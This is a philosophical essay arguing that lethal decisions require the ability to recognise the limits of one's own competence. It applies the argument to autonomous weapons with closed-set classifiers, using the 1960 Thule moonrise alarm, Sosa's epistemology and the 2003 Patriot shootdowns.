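# Knowing the limits of one's own competence as a condition of permissible lethal action

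## The argument and a false missile alarm that illustrates it

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. Many designs rely on automatic target recognition, software that detects and labels possible military targets in sensor data such as radar or camera images. Critics object to these weapons on several grounds, including accountability, human dignity and inaccuracy. A less familiar objection is that anyone who decides to kill must be able to tell when a situation lies outside what they understand, and that a program which sorts everything into a fixed list of categories cannot tell this. The objection would apply even to a program that labelled tanks better than any soldier.

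First-order competence is the ability to do a task, such as telling a tank from a truck. Second-order competence is the ability to judge whether that competence holds in the present situation. A radiologist has both if she reads adult chest X-rays very well and sends back a newborn's scan with a note that she has no training in those. A Cold War incident shows what happens when a machine has only first-order competence.

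### The moonrise at Thule

In 1960 the US Air Force was introducing the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of large radars meant to give North America at least fifteen minutes' warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The first station, near Thule in Greenland, began limited operation at the start of October. On 5 October its radar picked up echoes from the rising moon, and a level-five alarm, the highest then in use, appeared at the combat centre of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs.

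According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study for the Air Defense Command, each search radar at Thule projected two fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. The computers could use an object's position, course and speed in these beams to estimate a missile's path and predict where it would land. The moon entered the lower beam and, about twenty minutes later, the upper one.

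The moon's distance should have distinguished it from a missile. A radar calculates distance from the time between a pulse and its echo. An echo from 2,500 nautical miles, the estimated reach of Thule's search radars, takes about three hundredths of a second, while the moon's echo took 2.6 seconds. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that the moon's echo nevertheless looked just like the echo of a much nearer missile on the screens. By the time it returned, the radar had sent out many more pulses, and a receiver that pairs each echo with a recent pulse will compute a short distance for it.

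The designers had planned for some false alarms. In 1957, Ray reports, the Air Force required a network that would reject alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. But the moon was not on the list of harmless things that might look like missiles. (Only a few years earlier, engineers had still thought a radar echo from the moon remarkable.) After the alarm, technicians blocked moon returns from reaching the computer. Then vehicles driving near the reflectors set off false reports, as did signal generators that maintenance crews used. Satellites and their fragments came next, and the Air Force installed a modification for them in July 1961. Each repair added to the list, but none gave the system a way to respond to something not yet on it.

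Nobody launched a counter-attack, but accounts differ on why and on how close anyone came. Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed it. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues that the Institute for Defense Analyses produced for the Pentagon, gives the same reason and adds that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also disbelieved the warning. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) credits common sense. He writes that an informal conference met to assess the threat and found a massive attack very unlikely because international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

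Other accounts are more dramatic. Time describes a "frantic flap" spreading over the continent and bombers poised on their runways. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the system's certainty of an attack at 99.9 per cent, a figure absent from Ray's history, and notes that some accounts describe calm and others panic. The number of supposed missiles ranges from dozens in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* to nearly a thousand in Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*. That article also sets the scene inside Cheyenne Mountain, whereas Ray places the combat centre in a building at Ent Air Force Base. The two military histories are better evidence of what happened, although both come from institutions that had reason to prefer the calm version. All the accounts agree that the machine reported an attack at the top of its scale, that the moon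 was the cause, and that people did not believe the report.

Why they disbelieved the alarm matters a good deal to the argument about weapons. Missing impact predictions are a gap in the system's own output, and a programmer could have written a rule to hold back the alarm until the predictions arrived. No radar measures Khrushchev's whereabouts, so retellings that dwell on him present Thule as an example of human understanding that no machine of the time could have matched. The missing predictions are the better-documented reason, and they make Thule an example of a system that lacked a cross-check. Political context is also unreliable. Wright points out that the same ambiguous data could look quite different in a period of high tension, and if Khrushchev had just hurried home, that would have counted in favour of the alarm.

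### Correct according to the model

Smith used the moonrise to open a talk to physicians who had gathered in Budapest to discuss accidental nuclear war. The talk criticized program verification, the branch of computer science that aims to prove programs correct. He thought such a proof for the 1960 system, had anyone produced one, would not have prevented the alarm, and his reasoning applies to any computer that acts on the world.

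A designer begins with a model of the relevant part of the world, which sets out what objects there are and which of their properties matter. Every model leaves things out. For example, traffic lights that detect cars by their metal rely on a model in which all traffic is metal, so cyclists wait a long time at them. The designer then uses the model to write a specification, which states what the program should achieve, and the program, which lays down the steps for achieving it. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. But because both are written in the model's terms, the proof establishes only that the two descriptions agree. Smith proposed calling this "relative consistency" and thought that calling it correctness was somewhere between misleading and immoral.

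He gives a small example of how a program can meet its specification and still give an unwanted answer. Suppose the specification asks for two numbers whose product is C, and a program provably meets it. Someone enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof was sound, but whoever wrote the specification had forgotten to exclude the trivial answer. At Thule, the model of the world left out the moon, and a proof that a program meets its specification does not test whether the model matches the world. A program based on that model could have passed every check against its specification. Simulated attacks would not have exposed the omission either, because people build simulations from the same kind of model.

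Reasoning can stay inside a model, but action affects the world itself, as when a drug goes into a patient or a missile lands on a city. For Smith, people also discover that their models are wrong by acting and being surprised by the result. Learning this way requires adequate senses, the capacity to assess what they detect, the resources to revise the model, and "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes". Such recovery is not possible after a warning system triggers a nuclear war or a weapon kills the wrong person. This is a reason to want recognition of one's limits before a lethal act, although in most of life it can come afterwards.

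Smith's argument gives only limited support to the claim that machines in particular are unfit to kill, because he insists that people reason from partial models too. He argues that we should be uneasy about letting a computer decide in seconds whether to annihilate Europe, and uneasy for very similar reasons about requiring a person to decide that quickly. He suggested slowing the weapons down. He does see a difference in what we ask of people. We expect soldiers to be reliable and responsible, not provably correct. We may court-martial a soldier for blindly following an order into an atrocity, because we know that instructions can't cover every situation and we rely on his judgement when they don't. Smith thought the computers of 1985 were nowhere near meeting this standard, but he declined to argue that no machine could ever be responsible. The claim that some machines cannot recognise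 their limits because of how their makers build them is stronger than anything he defends.

The moonrise alarm also shows only one way that computers fail. Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification*, a response to Smith, notes that many recorded failures had mundane or social causes, such as human imprecision and carelessness. In June 1980, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a failed 46-cent chip and faulty message design put the digit 2 into warning messages that should have reported zero missiles. At Thule, by contrast, no part had broken, so testing every component would have revealed no fault.

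### The argument in numbered form

The objection to letting machines decide to kill has two premises.

1. Lethal action is permissible only if whoever decides on it can recognise situations outside their own competence. (This is the normative premise.)
2. Closed-world classifiers cannot recognise such situations, because of how engineers build them, and no amount of training changes this. (This is the structural premise.)
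3. Therefore, it is not permissible for a closed-world classifier to decide on lethal action.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, but only for weapons in which a closed-world classifier actually makes the decision. To extend it to autonomous weapons in general, a critic would have to show that no other part of the weapon, and no person behind it, recognises the limits of competence that the classifier fails to recognise. The main defence of the normative premise relies on a hunter's duty to judge his own competence. The premise states only a necessary condition, so someone who knows his limits perfectly may still have no right to kill.

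The argument depends heavily on the meaning of "can". No human recognises every situation that exceeds their understanding, so if the normative premise requires perfect recognition, it prohibits everyone from using lethal force, not just machines. If it requires only good enough recognition, the argument must specify how good, and the structural premise must establish that classifiers fall below that level. Whether they do is partly a question for experiment.

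A second ambiguity is in the phrase "whoever decides". One may doubt that a program decides anything in the morally relevant sense. On that view, the person who sent the weapon out makes the decision, and the normative premise concerns that person's understanding of the situation.

### Error, doubt and unrecognised ignorance

The argument concerns a machine's ability to recognize the limits of its competence, not just its tendency to make mistakes. Suppose a program has learned to label only tanks, trucks and artillery guns in aerial images. If it labels a truck under a muddy tarpaulin "tank", it has made an error on a question its makers prepared it for, and better training may well reduce the number of such errors. If it instead gives "tank" and "truck" nearly equal weight, its output indicates doubt, and an operator can see that the evidence is divided and act on that information.

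Unrecognised ignorance is different from both. The program receives an image of a combine harvester, for which it has no category, and returns "tank" with nothing in the output to show that anything is wrong. This is ignorance, and not just another error, because the answer would be no better founded if it happened to be right. The program might also label a new model of tank, unlike any in the training images, as "tank", and that label would be true only by luck.

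The computer's report at Thule was a case of unrecognised ignorance, while the officers were in doubt. They did not know that they were looking at the moon, but it was enough to see that the report did not fit the circumstances. Second-order competence therefore requires only noticing that a situation is strange and acting differently as a result. A test of it should not require a correct diagnosis of the situation.

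### Closed worlds and confidence scores

The term "closed world" comes from research on databases. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter 1977) distinguishes two ways for a program to answer questions from a stock of facts. Under the open-world assumption, the program affirms only what it can prove. Under the closed-world assumption, it also takes a simple statement to be false if it can find no proof that the statement is true. Travellers read an airline timetable in this second way. If it lists no flight from Oslo to Lima on Tuesday, they rightly conclude that there is none, because the airline undertakes to list all its flights.

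Everything depends on that undertaking. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a textbook section, requires the rules in the program to cover all the cases in which a statement is true. Reiter showed that the assumption can even produce contradictions. Suppose a database holds only the fact that a missile came from site A or site B. It can prove neither "it came from A" nor "it came from B", so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the original fact. He also proved that this never happens with Horn databases, a restricted but widely used class. In more ordinary cases, the danger is that the list is incomplete. Smith borrows a distinction between domains where people have clearly defined the relevant objects in advance, such as warehouse inventories and even the flight paths of airliners near an airport, and situations that involve intentional human agency. A battlefield is the second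 kind, because it includes an opponent who is trying to stay off the list.

A closed-set classifier, a program that must assign every input to one of a fixed list of known classes, applies the closed-world assumption to perception, and in one respect makes the problem worse. A closed-world database with no information about harvesters would at least treat "this object is a tank" as false, because it could not prove the statement. The classifier has to pick a label, so it identifies the harvester as something on its list, possibly as a tank.

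The label usually arrives with a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1. For each class the network first computes a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into confidences. With three classes and raw scores a, b and c, the confidence in the first class is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c)),

where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Exponentials are always positive, and the division makes the three confidences add up to 1. The table gives invented raw scores for two images, one of a tank and one of a harvester.

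| Label | Tank image: raw score | exp | Confidence | Harvester image: raw score | exp | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 6 | 403.43 | 0.976 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.976 |
| Truck | 2 | 7.39 | 0.018 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.018 |
| Artillery gun | 1 | 2.72 | 0.007 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.007 |

The confidences are the same for both images. Every raw score for the harvester is 2 lower than the corresponding score for the tank. Lowering all the scores by 2 divides every exponential in the numerator and denominator by exp(2), so the factor cancels. Softmax keeps only the differences between scores, so it discards the fact that the network found less in the harvester that resembled a tank, a truck or a gun.

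So a confidence of 0.976 means that "tank" is far ahead of the other two labels. It can be read as a 97.6 per cent chance that the object is a tank only if something else guarantees that the object is one of the three. A real network, unlike the one in this example, might well give the harvester three similar scores, and the resulting low confidence would at least look like doubt. But the formula does not ensure this, nor does it prevent an unfamiliar object from getting raw scores as high as a real tank's.

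### Three readings of the structural premise

The claim that closed-world classifiers cannot recognise what they do not understand has three possible meanings, and the evidence bears very differently on each.

On the missing-label reading, the fault is that the program's list of answers has no "none of these". Every closed-set classifier has this fault by definition, but it is the easiest one to repair. Engineers can build programs for open-set recognition, which label known classes and mark some inputs as unknown. If the structural premise meant only this, it would rule out closed-set classifiers but not the open-set programs that could replace them.

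On the training reading, the premise is about what a program can learn from examples. Training adjusts a program until its answers on known classes are right. Two programs might give the same answers for every picture of a tank, truck or gun but different answers for the harvester, and a training score computed from those pictures would be the same for both. Adding a fourth class called "other" helps only partly, because someone has to supply its examples, and that person will think of harvesters and school buses but perhaps not of the moon. Success on known classes therefore does not guarantee sensible behaviour elsewhere. But this does not show that sensible behaviour is impossible, so the training reading does not fully support the premise, which says "cannot".

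The situation reading concerns failures that would remain even if the machine detected odd inputs perfectly. Suppose it sees a tank of a familiar type, in good light and from a familiar angle, and labels it correctly, but the crew is trying to surrender, or the tank is a monument in a town square. A detector of odd inputs would not flag either case, because the tank looks familiar and the machine fails to account only for its circumstances. Khrushchev's presence in New York was a circumstance of this sort, and the radar would not have taken it into account however well it handled echoes. This is the deepest of the three readings and the hardest to confine to machines, since people also misjudge the circumstances of objects they have identified correctly.

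### Four replies

Defenders of autonomous weapons, or of some of them, have four main replies.

Machines can abstain, which means declining to decide, or to fire, unless a stated condition is met, such as confidence of at least 0.95. Abstention is also called the reject option. In the worked example, this rule would let the weapon fire at both the tank and the harvester, while a threshold of 0.99 would prevent it from firing at either. The two images have the same confidence score, so a rule based only on that score cannot separate them.

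Machines can also raise a novelty flag, which signals that an input seems unlike anything the system was trained on. The flag can use information that the confidence score leaves out, such as the harvester's lower raw scores, so it addresses the training reading more directly than a confidence threshold does.

People under stress misjudge their own competence too. The officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a Soviet missile warning in 1983, but other officers may have believed what their screens showed.

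Finally, commanders can know a weapon's limits themselves and send it only where those limits do not matter, as an officer might confine an anti-tank weapon to desert with no harvesters. This reply requires a person, rather than the weapon, to satisfy the normative premise, and that person must foresee before the launch what kinds of things the weapon will encounter.

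## A philosopher's hunter and the duty to judge one's own competence

The philosophical support for the normative premise comes from the theory of knowledge. Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, treats a belief as a kind of shot aimed at truth and asks what makes one shot better than another. His example is a hunter named Diana, who has to decide which shots to take as well as hit what she aims at. A book with the same title followed in 2011.

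### What makes a shot good

Sosa first grades a shot in three ways. It is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. Suppose an expert shoots an arrow that would normally reach the bullseye, but a gust of wind pushes it off course and a second gust pushes it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target due to the second gust rather than the archer's skill.

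These grades are enough to judge archers in a competition, who must shoot when their turn comes. Hunters can let a deer go, so we can also judge how well they choose their shots. Sosa calls a shot meta-apt if the hunter takes an appropriate risk through competence at choosing shots. Hunters fall short through rashness or timidity, or by failing to notice the risk. A shot is fully apt if it is apt because it is meta-apt. When Diana's shot is fully apt, she hits through skill, and it is no accident that her skill was equal to the shot, since she had correctly judged that it would be.

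Sosa imagines a hunter who has been drinking and shoots in stormy weather. He happens to be just sober enough to shoot well, and the wind happens to drop, so his shot is apt, meaning that it hits through skill. He still should not have taken it. The table compares this case with others.

| Case | Accurate | Adroit | Apt | Meta-apt | Fully apt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gusts of wind cancel out | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the choice | No |
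| A drunk hunter hits during a lull in the storm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Diana chooses and shoots well, but the deer bolts | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Diana judges her chances correctly and hits as a result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diana judges the deer too distant and holds fire | – | – | – | Yes | – |

Sosa counts holding fire as a performance because it aims to avoid failure. It can also be a mistake. In an interview with the philosopher Richard Marshall, he describes the hunter's full aim as shooting if, and only if, the shot would be apt. Someone who shot only at targets a foot away would almost never miss, but we would not think much of her as a hunter.

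A closed-set classifier is like the competition archer because it cannot decline to answer. If its makers connect its label to a weapon, they give it the hunter's task, which includes deciding whether to shoot, without the ability to decline a shot.

The comparison needs some care, though, because recognising the deer is part of how Diana chooses her shot, whereas recognition is a classifier's first-order task. The analogy works best if we treat the label, not the missile, as the shot. Sosa also uses it this way, since his subject is when to form a belief and when to suspend judgement.

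### Skill, shape and situation

Sosa told Marshall that complete competence depends on skill, shape and situation. Carter and McKenna, in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*, quote his account of driving. A good driver keeps her underlying skill even when she is asleep or drunk, but to be in proper shape she must be awake, sober and alert. She must also be in the right situation, with a vehicle under her control and suitable light and road surface.

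The same division applies to a weapon. Its skill is what it learned in training, its shape includes the condition of its sensors, and its situation covers the light, the distance and the kinds of object in front of it. On the night of the moonrise, the radar at Thule had its skill and was in good shape, but its designers had not planned for the situation. A machine that tests its own circuits before firing checks only its shape, and second-order competence also has to cover its skill and situation.

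The value of second-order competence appears over many shots, since it does not make any single shot more accurate. Suppose two hunters each hit nine times in ten at 20 metres and four times in ten at 60 metres. Over a season, each sees 50 deer at each distance. One shoots at all 100, hitting 45 near deer and 20 far ones and missing 35. The other knows her range and shoots only at the near deer, hitting 45 and missing 5. She gives up 20 hits to avoid 30 misses, which is worthwhile if a miss may kill a bystander.

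### From good shots to permissible killing

Whether a shot is good of its kind is a separate question from whether anyone should take it. Sosa told Marshall that a fully apt shot may be a "horrible murder" if the hunter is an assassin. Conversely, in Sosa's 2008 paper, someone defending himself aims at an attacker's head and hits the shoulder, which stops the attack. It was a bad shot, but a better one might have been murder, because the attack did not justify killing. The normative premise therefore needs a moral argument that Sosa does not supply.

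One such argument starts from who bears the risk. When Diana misjudges a long shot at a deer, the failure Sosa counts is her miss, but when a soldier misjudges whether the figure in a doorway is a fighter, someone who never agreed to the risk may die.

If a hunter fires at rustling in a thicket and kills a deer, most of us would say he acted wrongly even though he harmed no one, because he had no way of telling the deer from a child. We object to how he took the risk, which is what Sosa evaluates with his concept of meta-aptness. If killing people must meet at least this standard, someone who cannot tell when his identifications are unreliable will meet it only by luck.

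This supports the normative premise, but the example shows only that somebody should have judged the risk competently before the shot. It does not show that the hunter had to be the one to judge it, since a companion with a clear view of the thicket could have told the hunter to go ahead.

### Knowing that one does not know

In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) opposes the Ignorance Thesis, the claim that someone who acts from ignorance is culpable for the act only if she is culpable for the ignorance. The thesis is attractive in cases like one from Harman (2011), in *Does moral ignorance exculpate?*, where Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee believing it is sugar and may be blameless for poisoning him. Guerrero's counterexample mainly concerns moral ignorance, such as not knowing whether an act is wrong, and he defends it with the moral principle in his title. He suggests that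 the principle also counts against killing and eating certain animals.

The principle addresses agents who know that they are ignorant. It fits the officers at Thule, who were aware of their doubt, but it may not apply at all to a program that labels a harvester "tank" with a confidence of 0.976, because nothing in the program registers ignorance. Taken alone, the principle even seems to favour oblivious agents, since it gives a soldier a reason to hold his fire only if he notices that the situation is beyond his competence. The normative premise removes this advantage by requiring agents to be able to notice when this is so.

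Guerrero is also writing about culpability, while the premise is about what is permissible. Anne may be blameless, but anyone who knew what was on the spoon should have stopped her. Even if a program cannot be blamed for anything, a rule about blame can still apply to the people who build or use it. An engineer or commander who fields a weapon that cannot detect its own ignorance, and who could have known this, may be culpable for what it does. Guerrero's counterexample does not threaten this reasoning. It is meant to show that people can be to blame for acting in ignorance even when the ignorance is not their fault, and it leaves open that they can also be to blame when it is.

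In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) asks how certain a soldier must be that a person is a combatant before killing them, and what risks soldiers must accept to themselves and their mission to avoid killing civilians by mistake. He rejects the "Balancing Approach", which he says leading states and scholars have adopted. Under this approach, the certainty and risk required both vary with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations, so a sufficiently valuable target could justify an attack on rather weak evidence.

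*Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque and Al-Hakim, 2012), the record of a seminar under the same title, summarises Haque's objection that balancing ignores the moral differences between killing and letting die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. His alternative, "Deontological Targeting", sets a minimum level of certainty that soldiers must reach before using deadly force. Deontological theories hold that some duties do not depend simply on adding up good and bad outcomes. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) observes that a single threshold is a common way of thinking about the problem. The law also has its own rules for cases of doubt.

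Haque's minimum threshold is only as reliable as the certainty measured against it. A classifier that confidently misidentifies a harvester can meet the threshold, and so can a soldier who feels certain because of a rumour. The threshold therefore does not replace second-order competence, because someone still has to judge whether the soldier's or the machine's confidence is justified in the present case.

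### A weapon that must know before it kills

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) applies Sosa's theory to weapons design. She asks what such weapons would have to know, without trying to settle whether they are ethical. Sosa calls an apt belief "animal knowledge". "Reflective knowledge" also requires the believer to have a competent view of how reliable that belief is. Devitt combines Sosa's theory with the Bayesian approach, in which an agent's beliefs have degrees between 0 and 1 and the agent revises them as evidence comes in.

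She imagines three machines. The first acts only when it has knowledge, which makes it dependable in a narrow domain. Her example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. The second acts on probabilities that may fall short of knowledge, as a supply vehicle does when it predicts the paths of nearby objects and plans a route between them. The third is a drone that does both. It flies and classifies its video on the basis of probabilities, but before targeting anyone with lethal intent it must have reflective knowledge, reached through checks within the machine and appropriate human input and control.

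A standard that rises with the stakes is sensible. People take more care before cutting down a tree near a house than before choosing a queue. But the drone's two modes are not independent. Devitt places video classification among the low-risk tasks, and the lethal decision will presumably rely on it. If the classifier has mislabelled a harvester as a tank, a later check that looks only at the label will miss the error. A reflective check would have to use the original image or some other source.

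It is also unclear how a machine would get reflective knowledge. Devitt suggests that future weapons might use layered probabilistic models, in which general assumptions at the higher levels constrain how the lower levels interpret evidence, but she reports no trial of this. Her example of an existing weapon with the combined design is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which compares the ground below with stored maps and corrects its course. This keeps the missile on a path that people have chosen, but it does not assess whether anyone should still attack the target.

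Devitt's defence of the Phalanx clearly relies on the closed-world assumption. The gun checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship and whether its speed lies within set limits. She considers this safe because only offensive weapons made by humans could meet the criteria. That may well be true at sea most of the time, but it is a claim about everything that might ever approach a ship, and the gun cannot check it. She says that people alter the parameters if an incident occurs. The Air Force did much the same at Thule after each false alarm.

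Devitt discusses a more promising case. A drone normally identifies targets by combining its own camera with confirmation from an operator and from intelligence reports. Then its communications fail, leaving only the camera. She thinks the drone may have to withdraw, because the camera alone might not justify a claim to know. This is a modest form of second-order competence, since the drone only has to detect that it has lost sources it normally relies on. However, its designers had to foresee that particular loss.

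### Is reliability enough?

Some defenders of autonomous weapons would reject this whole approach. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that "killer robots" can be permissible if they distribute the risks of war fairly. On views like these, a weapon should be judged by how often it kills the wrong people and who bears that risk. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than a thoughtful soldier, it seems perverse to prefer the soldier because he reflects on his limits.

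The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has made a similar point about knowledge. In Carter and McKenna's reconstruction, he asks us to consider an agent that is "maximally reliable and maximally unreflective", and he sees nothing deficient in it. Carter and McKenna reply that such an agent would miss many truths about its own beliefs and might lack understanding. These are good replies in epistemology, but they don't help the critic of weapons, because a villager whom a missile spares gains nothing if the missile also has more true beliefs about itself.

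A better reply concerns what a reliability figure means, since it always describes performance over some collection of cases. Suppose a weapon labels 99 per cent of familiar vehicles correctly and makes the right decision about half of the unfamiliar ones. If one vehicle in ten is unfamiliar, its overall success rate is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941.

If half the vehicles are unfamiliar, the rate falls to 0.745, even though the weapon has not changed. A trial with only familiar vehicles would give 0.99, and someone must judge whether that figure applies today. Knowing when to trust a measure of reliability is a second-order competence, so appealing to reliability does not remove the need for such competence.

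Devitt adds that faulty software may repeat its error in hundreds or thousands of machines, whereas one soldier's misjudgement affects a single unit. Because of this difference, which an average can hide, she expects people to require much greater competence of a weapon than of a soldier in the same conditions.

These replies do not defeat the objection completely. If somebody had established that a weapon was extremely reliable in every situation it would meet, its lack of further awareness would be a weak reason to forbid it. Reflection also does not always help. Kornblith cites evidence that people are bad at identifying the causes of their own beliefs and often invent justifications when they reflect. For instance, the colours of a politician's campaign material can affect how trustworthy voters find him without their realising it. Other studies have found benefits, such as better problem-solving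 when people put their reasoning into words, and Carter and McKenna consider the question open. A critic should therefore value second-order competence for the errors it prevents, and must show in each case that it prevents them.

### Does every judgement need another?

Suppose Diana must judge whether she is competent to take a shot. If she must also judge whether she is competent to make that judgement, she needs a third level of judgement, then a fourth, and she will never finish in time to shoot. A premise that required all of this would forbid everyone to kill, even in self-defence.

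Sosa faces a version of this problem in his theory of knowledge. He told Marshall that nobody can give independent reasons for every belief without going in a circle or continuing forever, so it makes no sense to demand them. Some circles are harmless. For example, scientists use their eyes to study how eyes work, and what they learn can give them better grounds for trusting their eyes. This removes the demand for endless levels, but it offers little reassurance about weapons, because a check that draws on the same faulty information as the original judgement may just confirm it.

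Henderson and Horgan (2013) give a more useful answer in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge*. They agree with Sosa that a good hunter is sensitive to risk, but deny that she needs a separate belief about her competence. Her training may have built the sensitivity into the skill. They describe a biologist who identifies birds at a glance and has also learned which species live in which forests. When she sees what looks like a pine grosbeak in an Appalachian cove forest, where that species would be very unusual, she hesitates, and she can do so without thinking about how reliable her eyesight is.

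The regress never starts, because the normative premise requires that signs of unsuitable conditions affect what the agent does, and this sensitivity can be part of the ability to do the task. Carter and McKenna explain Sosa's view similarly. A second-order competence can guide a belief only if the person treats reasons to doubt her ability as reasons to doubt the beliefs it produces. They also note that Sosa does not require conscious reflection.

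If people can acquire sensitivity to risk through training and feedback, with no inner commentary, critics of autonomous weapons will find it harder to insist that a machine must lack it. Henderson and Horgan believe that many animals have it too. Their view is stricter than Sosa's in another respect, since they hold that a belief formed with no sensitivity to risk is not knowledge of any kind. On their account, a program without this sensitivity doesn't know that it sees a tank even when it is right. The case against a given weapon then depends on whether its design makes it respond to signs of trouble.

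### Taking the lights for granted

Competent people rely on many conditions they do not check. Sosa gives the example of athletes playing at night under lights, who need not first check that the lights will stay on. Carter and McKenna report a similar case of his, in which a basketball player shoots calmly indoors although high winds would ruin her shots at every other venue nearby. If players may take light and still air for granted, perhaps it is also permissible for a weapon to operate without checking that everything in its path is a tank, a truck or a gun.

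But Sosa also thinks that relying on a favourable background can limit what a person knows. He discusses a well-known case in which a traveller looks at a real barn, unaware that most of the apparent barns in the area are façades. The traveller sees well and the light is good, so Sosa grants him animal knowledge that it is a barn, but not reflective knowledge, because he could too easily have been looking at a façade without noticing the difference.

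The athletes are better placed than the traveller. They rely on the lights as a background condition without checking them, but if the lights fail, they can see it and stop the game. The empty sky behind the missiles was also a background condition for the radar at Thule, but the computer could not detect that it had changed.

On a battlefield, an enemy may also tamper with the information a combatant relies on. Devitt describes a combatant in a tank who is about to fire at a building when a data feed warns her that civilians are walking past it. An enemy has faked the warning to stop her, but by coincidence there really are civilians outside. Her belief is true, and she has good reason for it because the feed has always been reliable, but she would have believed the same if the street had been empty. If the fake feed had shown an empty street while civilians were there, she might have killed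 them without any sign that something was wrong.

No soldier could detect a perfect fake of this kind, so the normative premise cannot reasonably require it. A fairer standard is that whoever decides to kill must respond to signs that a competent person in that position could detect, and must not rely on a background condition that an enemy is able and motivated to change unless someone is monitoring it. This makes the premise weaker and less exact than its original wording suggests. It also applies the same test to people and machines.

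### The agent, the act or the procedure

It is too lenient to require only that a person have a general ability to recognise her limits, much as a surgeon needs a licence. The premise could be read this way, since the phrase "whoever decides" could place the condition on the agent. But the drunk hunter may be an excellent judge of risk when sober, and so have the general ability, even though he did not use it before this shot.

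Requiring each killing to result from a competent judgement of the risk on that occasion would deal with his case. This requirement comes close to Sosa's full aptness. But one person rarely does all the judging. A pilot may release a bomb on coordinates that she can't verify, relying on an observer who can see the target. If she had to judge everything herself, the condition would prohibit much careful conduct as well as careless conduct.

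Sosa told Marshall that when we believe what someone tells us, our own competence may be only a small part of what makes the belief true, just as a receiver shares the credit for a touchdown with the quarterback and the players who protected him. This suggests that the condition on killing could apply to the whole decision procedure, including the observer, the commander, the weapon and the links between them. Some part of that procedure must be able to recognise when the situation has gone beyond the competence of the other parts, and to stop the attack.

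This is the most defensible version, because the people at risk need an effective check and have little reason to care where it is. It also considerably weakens the argument against autonomous weapons, since a commander's knowledge of the classifier's limits can satisfy the condition. But her knowledge has to stay accurate until the weapon strikes. If she sends an anti-tank weapon into an empty desert and a farmer drives a harvester across it an hour later, her judgement was sound when she made it, but the procedure meets the condition only if she can learn of the harvester and call the weapon off, or if the weapon can detect that something is wrong.

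## Patriot batteries that misread friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires interceptor missiles at aircraft and other missiles. A radar, a classifying program, a crew and a headquarters all contribute to decisions to fire, so the two losses are test cases for whether any part of such a procedure can detect an error in another.

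Patriot's program classified targets using rules written by engineers, rather than learning its categories from examples as newer image classifiers do. The radar records a moving object's position, course and speed as a track, and the program compares the track with the criteria for each kind of target. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the batteries in Iraq defended troops against tactical ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. They had no orders to defend the area against aircraft.

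### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry into the first loss. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Tornado had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when the Patriot missile hit it, killing both airmen instantly.

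The jet's descent was enough to match the flight profile of a missile. The criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that they included a jet coming in to land. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The other part of the rule concerned identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a radar unit sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft automatically replies. Patriot treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The battery queried the Tornado and got no reply. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used.

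The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Ground crew had tested the IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Yet the investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The aircrew could have followed a procedure for flying home with a failed IFF, but only if they had known that theirs had failed.

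Treating an aircraft as hostile because it doesn't reply is the closed-world assumption again, and it is safe only if every friendly aircraft replies. The failed query also gave the crew little independent evidence for the label, since the lack of a reply was already one of the criteria for it.

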